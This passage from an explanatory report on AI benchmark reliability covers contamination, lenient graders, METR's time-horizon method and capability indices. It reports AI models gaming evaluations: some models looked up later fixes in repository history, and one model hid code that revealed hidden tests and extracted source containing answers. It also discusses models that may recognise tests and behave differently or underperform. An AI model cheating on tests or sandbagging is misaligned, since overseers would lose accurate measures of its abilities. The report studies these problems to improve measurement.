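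The disguise may make a task harder even for a model that has never seen it, because names carry meaning. Any programmer can infer something about what a class does from the name `QuerySet`, whereas `LedgerSuite` is misleading. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.3% with or without the disguise. This result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence. If the disguise cut the score by the same proportion as on the old tasks, the drop would be only about 4 points, or four to five tasks, and the standard error of a 17.3% score on 110 tasks is 3.6 points. The disguise may also leave some memories intact, so the true effect of contamination could be larger than the table suggests. Every model still solved more than a third of its old tasks with the disguise.

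Researchers can also compare scores on old and new tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% on the newer tasks. However, the newer tasks may be harder, which is the same ambiguity as with ExploitBench. Keeping the tasks private is the surest protection, although Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private tests take longer to saturate than public ones.

### Exploiting the grader

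When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. The copies of software projects that models received in this test included each project's change history, so some models could look up the later change that fixed the issue they were meant to solve. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports an analysis by Datacurve, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had looked up the fix in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Most other models had not, so a loophole like this can change the ranking of models as well as raise scores.

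Datacurve has an interest in the finding, because it makes a competing test, DeepSWE. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. But the loophole is familiar. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history after the issue and blocks internet access so that models can't look up the human solution. Testers can find models doing this by searching the logs for commands that display later changes, and measure the effect by rerunning the tasks without the history.

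A model can also benefit from a lenient grader without looking for a loophole. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the checks hardly tested the requested feature. One task was to let people register without an email address, but the checks always supplied one. In another task, the checks copied a bug from the original project, so a correct solution would fail.

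OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 after its own audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies one space but the hidden check requires two.

The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is higher than the audit would lead us to expect. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and they chose lenient checks as the most common fault for 9.4% of all tasks. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the total, have faults that should mostly make them harder to pass. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 75%. Since the top model scored 80.3%, it must have passed some of them by guessing, remembering or looking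 up the missing details, unless the reviewers were too quick to call a task broken.

### Choosing what to report

Developers can also raise a published score by choosing which result to publish. On a 500-question test, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and reports only the highest score, that score will on average be about 2 points above the typical one, even after accounting for all ten versions answering the same questions. That is a third of the gain on SWE-bench Verified over the last six months. Readers who see only the highest score can't correct for this.

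Developers also choose which tasks to count. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably on their computers. These omissions probably had little effect on the scores. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks for the same reason, calculates that doing so could change a score by at most 3.2 points. For GPT-5 Mini, the difference was 0.1 points. An outside group can fix this problem by running every model on the same tasks with the same settings and publishing all the results.

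### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise a test because it remembers the task or because the setting looks artificial. It may then behave more carefully than it would with real users, or perform worse than it could. Testers look for such recognition by reading the model's reasoning for remarks about tests, and by comparing its behaviour on pairs of tasks that differ only in how realistic they seem. Neither method is conclusive, since a model can react to a clue without mentioning it.

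Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters most for tests of how it tends to behave. Recognition cannot help a model solve a problem beyond its ability unless it has also memorized the answer. But it can make a low score misleading, because a low score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model performed as well as it could.

### Which tasks become tests

Thomas Kwa of METR writes that he and his colleagues, like most benchmark developers, mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years, so the tasks are not a random sample of the work people do. This is sensible, because a test on which every model scores zero is of little use for comparing them. But it also means that scores on a new test tend to rise quickly, whether or not models improve much at other work. Suppose models can do 300 of the 1,000 tasks in a job, and a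 test maker picks 50 that are just beyond their ability. When models learn those 50, their test score rises from 0% to 100%, while the share of the job they can do rises from 30% to 35%.

Test makers also prefer tasks that a program can grade. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

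Kwa points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. In reinforcement learning with automatic grading, a model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to good marks. This requires a task and a grader, which is what a benchmark consists of. Developers can therefore train on thousands of tasks in the same format as a test without using any of its questions. Kwa argues that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, a test maker would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies use in training, which is hard.

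Grading the same work by a different standard can help detect this kind of training. If models are learning to pass automatic checks more than to write good code, their scores should rise faster than maintainers' approval. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores did, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. So there is solid evidence of a gap between the two standards, but hardly any evidence that it is growing.

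### Goodhart's law and where it stops

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes to a training method. Each change alters the score by a + g, where a is a gain in ability that carries over to other tasks and g is a gain on this test alone. Assume that both vary independently around zero, a with a standard deviation of 1 point and g with 2 points. The best of the 20 changes will then raise the score by about 4.2 points on average. The share of that gain that reflects real ability is

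Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(g)) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%,

or about 0.8 points. The developer has done nothing dishonest, and the model has improved, but by much less than the score suggests. Bean and colleagues describe the same process across the whole field. When many researchers try to improve on one popular test, the methods that survive are the ones that suit it.

The formula also shows that the law has little force when the only way to gain points is to gain the ability, because g then does not vary and the whole increase is real. Training on a task can build the ability the task is meant to test, as practice does for people. A model that has learned from thousands of software repairs may actually be better at repairing software. Even its familiarity with Django, which counts as a distortion in the disguise experiment, is useful to a company that uses Django.

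On some benchmarks, a model can hardly raise its score without improving the ability being tested. Nobody could have trained GPT-6 Astra on the answers to the conjectures it resolved in FrontierMath Erdős, because no one had them, and a proof of an open conjecture is valuable however the model learned to find it. For most tests, the way to check whether a higher score reflects greater ability is to give the model new tasks in a different format and see how much of the improvement remains.

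### Whether the label was right to begin with

A test can measure the wrong thing even if nobody has optimised for it. Researchers call this a lack of construct validity, and many test makers do little to rule it out. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 benchmarks that remained. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the test was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

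When two experts read the same paper, their judgments agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without going through a conference. It assesses how well test makers justified their tests, so a poorly justified test may still work.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Rankings on "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests were often as similar to each other as rankings on two tests with the same label. If the tests measured the abilities they are labeled with, rankings on two reasoning tests should be more alike than rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test.

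The benchmarks' scoring format mattered more than the concept they were labelled with. When the researchers divided scoring into three formats (multiple choice, exact matching and grading by another AI model), a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When they used only two, AI grading and everything else, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings at all.

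This does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in language models. Larger and better-trained models tend to improve at both, so the rankings would look alike even if the abilities were separate, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this. Their evidence is more convincing for single tests. BBQ tests social bias with questions about ambiguous situations. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracks their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only measure of bias that developers report for a new model, so what looks like a reduction in bias may just be better reasoning.

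## METR's time horizon, a measure that reached its limit

A test score is easier to interpret when it is tied to something outside the test. METR did this for programming by expressing a model's ability in human working time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains this choice. AI agents seemed to have most of the skills needed for single steps but struggled to string many steps together, and the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR's chart of these time horizons became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. By May 2026 the tasks behind the chart had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could no longer measure those models reliably.

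### From human times to a curve

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate or on the time someone needed while checking the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

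Time Horizon 1.1, the set of tasks that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person seconds, and none takes more than 30 hours. Some ask the model to look up a fact, others to write a function or train a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories). Each model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

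P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and P is the model's chance of success. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the item response curve again, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. In ordinary item response theory, analysts estimate difficulty from the test takers' answers, but METR takes it from the human times.

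Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. So a model with a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task would still fail one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that estimate is unreliable. Thomas Kwa of METR thinks measuring the 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

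### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete, but METR does not report the models' times.

A model with a two-hour horizon tends to succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would have all passed or all failed, but 83% of them did. Running a model many more times on the same tasks therefore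 adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

The human in the comparison is a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the code could do much of the same work faster. The tasks are also self-contained. METR's follow-up work on other fields found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

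Measuring tasks by how long they take people makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for models. On METR's software tasks they clearly are, but when METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time a person needed barely predicted whether a model would succeed. OpenAI found something similar with SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where a job's price did not correlate with models' success. Price should roughly follow hours of work, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why it failed to predict the results.

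### Running out of long tasks

Most of the tasks behind the original chart took METR's contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and removed or changed some flawed ones. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The next month Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose horizon was already longer than eight hours.

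METR's margins of error had usually been a factor of about two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had more often guessed their lengths than measured them. The upper limits are much further from the estimates than the lower limits are, because METR has plenty of shorter tasks to show that a model is not weak but few long ones to show how strong it is.

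Doubling a model's time horizon changes its results on the longest tasks by about as much as chance does. On a curve with β = 0.6, a model whose horizon doubles from 16 to 32 hours improves from 60% to 70% on eight-hour tasks and from 41% to 51% on 30-hour tasks. On 31 tasks, an improvement of 10 points is about three more successes, and the standard error of a score near 50% is 9 points.

METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When it added the model to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The interval is narrower relative to the estimate than the one for Opus 4.6, but that is no reason to trust it more. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its own tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. This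 can't show how a model would do on 50-hour tasks if the suite has none.

A month later, in June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR detected such attempts and whether it counted them. If a frontier model cheats mostly on long tasks, these choices affect the few results that determine its horizon.

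### Why passing more easy tasks can lower the horizon

In March 2026 METR published an analysis by Alexander Barry of how much the horizons depended on statistical choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Barry's strangest result came from tasks shorter than 15 minutes, a few of which Opus 4.6 had failed. When Barry changed those failures to passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

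This happens because METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, which gives very surprising results a large influence. Suppose a curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of passing an easy task, and the model fails. That one failure counts against the curve as much as ten failures on tasks with even odds. Models do sometimes fail trivial tasks, so the best-fitting curve is flatter, which makes such failures less surprising. A flatter curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, where METR has little data to correct it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve can be steeper.

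Barry also found that the change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to just over two hours. Together with the new 50% horizon, this implies a slope of about 0.93 instead of 0.6. The two curves then predict these success rates:

| Human time | Actual results (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | Short tasks changed to passes (h = 9 hours, β = 0.93) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
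| 5 hours 20 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

The curves cross at a little over five hours. The steeper curve predicts more success on tasks shorter than that and less on longer ones. The predictions for long tasks change because the formula extrapolates from short ones, even though the model's performance on long tasks is the same. The effect was large only for Opus 4.6, probably because its time horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

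Barry tried several other curves, including ones that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A simple curve that gives all models the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and a cautious analyst might leave those tasks out in case a model has trained on them. Leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but reduced Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from five research engineering tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.5 had solved four of them in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 solved the same four in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not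 trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar tasks elsewhere, so Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Errors in the human times add further uncertainty. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated, and a model that passes them gets too much credit.

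To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added increasing amounts of random error to the human times and extended the resulting trend in the horizons back to zero error. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes with only private tasks. The method is very uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the data. When Barry added about as much error as the times already contain, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

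The same attempts by the same model can therefore support a horizon of 12 hours or one of 5 hours 20 minutes. The lower figure is just inside METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's intervals reflected the uncertainty, but people usually quoted the estimate without them.

### Uncertain levels, a firmer trend

An error that changes every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. If every task really takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is also half as long, but the doubling time stays the same. Only errors that differ between short and long tasks can change the trend.

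*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports this. It reanalysed METR's data without treating the human times as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28–47%, because giving up after ten hours is evidence that a task takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

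METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, long tasks look shorter than they would if the same people had done every task, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because METR has not published the necessary data.

A related weakness, which Kwa describes, is that most of the longer tasks have estimated lengths instead of measured ones. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. Such an error matters more over short periods. If METR overestimates the lengths of the long tasks by a factor of two, one of the measured doublings never happened. Over six years with a doubling every seven months, correcting the error lengthens the doubling time only to 7.8 months. Over one year with a doubling every four months, it lengthens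 the doubling time to six months. The long-run trend is therefore much more secure than the evidence for a recent acceleration.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, asked whether human time measures difficulty equally well for tasks of every length. METR assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data on all 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes over most of the range, but barely at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

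Their estimates predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a straight-line model did, on all twelve measures. The methods differed most for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimates fell outside METR's original intervals. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how models have improved on this set of tasks, but a worse guide to how many hours of human work that improvement represents.

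Extending the measure to longer tasks is risky for the same reason. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If it hardly rises between 30 and 200 hours, a slightly better model could appear to jump from a horizon of days to one of weeks, while if it rises unusually fast, real progress could look like a standstill. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually speed up. But a range of task lengths over which difficulty hardly rises could produce a similar curve for a while.

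### Why long tasks are slow and costly to build

METR could avoid many of these problems with hundreds of long tasks and reliable measurements of how long people take to complete them. But Kwa calls both building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive", and writes that METR did only as much as it needed to get a sufficiently robust result.

METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. For a task that takes a month, or 167 working hours, four successful attempts require 668 hours of skilled work. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 long tasks, and four successful attempts at each of that many month-long tasks would take one person more than ten years. That assumes everyone succeeds, but contractors often fail or give up, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

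Designing the tasks is also difficult. METR wants each task to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The task also has to be self-contained and gradable by a program, and few jobs that take months meet both conditions. METR's suite has no tasks that require a conversation with a person, so Kwa thinks there is no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean.

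Even when the tasks are already built, an evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks. The runs should take only about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check the attempts that look like cheating.

Models keep improving while METR builds a new task suite. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a suite whose longest tasks are four times as long stays useful for only about seven months longer than the old one. If the new suite takes six months to build, the models' horizons will have tripled by the time it is ready.

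### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR presented a longer suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". TH2 includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite.

The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. The long-run trend in the original paper was one doubling every six to seven months, or about threefold to fourfold growth each year. Kwa had already noted similarly fast growth in the nine months after the original paper,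 when horizons grew about sixfold, doubling every 3.5 months.

METR lacks a full set of human times for the longer tasks, so it relies on estimates of their difficulty. The accuracy of such estimates is known only for the old suite, where Barry compared researchers' estimates with the times of people who later completed the same tasks and found that 80% were within a factor of four. If estimates for the new tasks are equally good, a task that METR lists at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160. Errors like these mostly average out over many tasks if they are independent, but not if the estimators share a bias, such as consistently underestimating how long it takes to find the last bug in a large program.

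A shared bias in METR's estimates for the long tasks could greatly change the doubling time. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 40 hours for Astra, released in September. That is about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. If the estimates are twice as high as they should be, Astra's horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time is more than nine months. If they are half as high as they should be, the doubling time is about 2.6 months. Both errors are well within the range METR has seen before. The estimate of 3.6 months should be more reliable if it draws on a longer period, but the newest part of the trend depends almost entirely on how well people can guess the length of work that few of them have done.

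### Tasks that need judgment

METR also gave models work that a program cannot easily grade, because AI research involves more than writing code that passes tests. It had begun shifting toward such work in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with only five tasks. One was a cost-limited version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

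In one task in the November update, models had to design a new test of AI ability. METR's researchers judged the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

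The reports differ on whether any model cleared METR's bar in the design task. Faisal writes that none did on work that needs judgment, whereas Newsroom America reports that the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations. Since no design was found to be useful, Newsroom America's account can be right only if a design could clear the bar without being useful. Either way, the models had improved, because METR had placed models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

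Results on judgment tasks may be weaker because models are trained with automatic grading, which is hard to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue. If that is the main reason, the gap could last as long as this kind of training remains the main source of progress. But we would also expect the improvement in designing evaluations if judgment were developing more slowly or had started from a lower level. The evidence covers only two kinds of task, rated on a verbal scale, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

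Other evidence also suggests that METR's horizons don't carry over to less tidy work. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

METR cannot yet draw a second chart for judgment. It would need many tasks that require judgment, graders who agree, and a scale for measuring improvement from year to year. Human time may be the wrong scale, because an experienced researcher can take a minute to spot a bad idea that a beginner would not spot in a week. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

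## Linked scales and other ways to keep measuring

When a test stops being informative, researchers usually replace it with a harder one, but a model's 40% on the new test can't be compared directly with its predecessor's 95% on the old one. METR could keep using the same scale when it moved to longer tasks because both of its test suites measure difficulty by how long tasks take humans. Most tests share no such unit, but researchers can build a common scale, called a capability index, from the results of models that have taken both the old test and the new one.

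### How an index joins old tests to new ones

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They treat a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question, and predict a model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, so a model with C = D scores 50%. The slope α is steep if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. The researchers estimate every C, D and α together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. They don't use release dates or computing power as inputs, so the method doesn't assume that models improve.

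Their data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. The method works despite these gaps if enough models link the benchmarks, so the researchers left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, because only the difference between them matters. They also stay the same if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The public ECI stretches and shifts these numbers, which puts GPT-5 at about 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, in the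 data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI, known as AECI. According to the summary in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines public benchmarks with Anthropic's own and can score a model that has been tested on only some of them. An AECI of 150 isn't equivalent to an ECI of 150, because the two indices use different tests.

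### Three models and two tests

In an invented example of linking, models X and Y have scores on both an old test and a new one, while model Z, which came out later, has a score only on the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 12% |
| Y | 88% | 50% |
| Z | not taken | 88% |

Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α. If we set the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, X has a capability of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and Y has about 2. Y scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must also be 2. X's capability is one unit below that difficulty, and its score of 12% makes the logarithm about −2, so the new test's slope must be 2. Z scores 88% on the new test, so its capability is 2 + 2/2 = 3.

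Z never took the old test, but it would score about 95% on it. Progress on that test would seem to slow, with a gain of 15 points from X to Y and 7 from Y to Z, but the two steps are equal on the linked scale.

One shared model is not enough for this. If X had skipped the new test, Y's result would still give the new test a difficulty of 2, but nothing would determine the test's slope. With a slope of 1, Z would have a capability of 4, and with a slope of 4 it would have 2.5. We would know that Z is better than Y but not by how much. The software would still print a number, but it would depend on the penalty for extreme values.

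### When every component test is full

An index outlasts any single test, but it can't measure models that have reached the top of every test in it. Suppose the new test has 100 questions and no harder test exists. A model with 98 correct answers gets a capability of 3.9, and one with 99 gets 4.3. That one question moves the estimate by about a third of the distance between X and Y. With 100 correct answers, the estimate is infinite unless the penalty keeps it finite. Errors in the answer key instead cap the estimate. If two answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98 and gets 3.9, and so does any more capable model.

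A harder test added at that point is too late to repair the scale. To set the harder test's slope, we need to know how far apart two models are in the old units. If they score 98 and 99 on the old test, they are an estimated 0.35 units apart, with a standard error of about 0.6. They could be equal or a full unit apart, and that uncertainty would affect every later distance on the scale. The harder test therefore has to be added while some models still score in the middle range on both tests.

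When a benchmark is so new that hardly any model does well on it, almost all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. A shortage of results on hard benchmarks may also explain why Gemini 3 Pro's range extends 4.4 points above its estimate but only 2.5 below.

Anthropic's index still gave its newest models different scores in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, and an unreleased model from November scored 186.3, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). We can't tell from the index alone whether this roughly seven-point difference came from a large improvement on hard tests or from a few more correct answers on tests where scores were already near the maximum.

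### The problem of units

An index can put models in the right order even if the distances between them mean nothing, but many claims about AI progress depend on those distances. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, for example, uses the index to argue that Anthropic made many months of normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. This argument requires a point to represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Critics call the lack of such a consistent unit the y-axis problem.

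One version of the criticism is that most benchmarks are collections of convenient tasks, and the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. If 60 of 300 mathematics problems depend on the same trick, a model that learns the trick gains 20 percentage points at once, which looks like a leap in mathematical ability. Such a test can still show roughly which model is better, or that a model has reached some milestone, but not that progress has slowed or that AI is halfway to some goal. Combining many benchmarks would fix this if their distortions were independent. But benchmark makers mostly write tests that separate the models available at the time, so twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only three or four independent observations.

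A second criticism applies to the index itself, whose distances come from the assumed shape of the curve. In the example above, X, Y and Z have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. We could instead describe every model by H = exp(C) and every test by T = exp(D), and write the formula as

score = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^α).

This second formula predicts exactly the same scores, so no test result could show which version is right. But it puts the models at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which makes the step from Y to Z 2.7 times as large as the step from X to Y. The formula is also METR's time-horizon curve, with different letters. So a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential curve on METR's can describe the same progress.

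Reading either chart as a direct measure of capability leads to odd results. METR's estimate rose from just under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to hours, that one update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5.

The mix of tests also changes over time. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years of its data as in the two years before, with the speed-up beginning in April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared at about that time. Many new benchmarks also appeared then in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the things these models do best. The slopes of those benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Part of the speed-up may therefore come from a change in what the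 index measures. METR also found a speed-up in 2024, but it may be distorted in the same way, because METR's suite moves from very short tasks to multi-step ones as models improve.

Ho and colleagues partly support this worry, acknowledging that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Adding more coding tests to the index would raise Claude's position even if no model had changed. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

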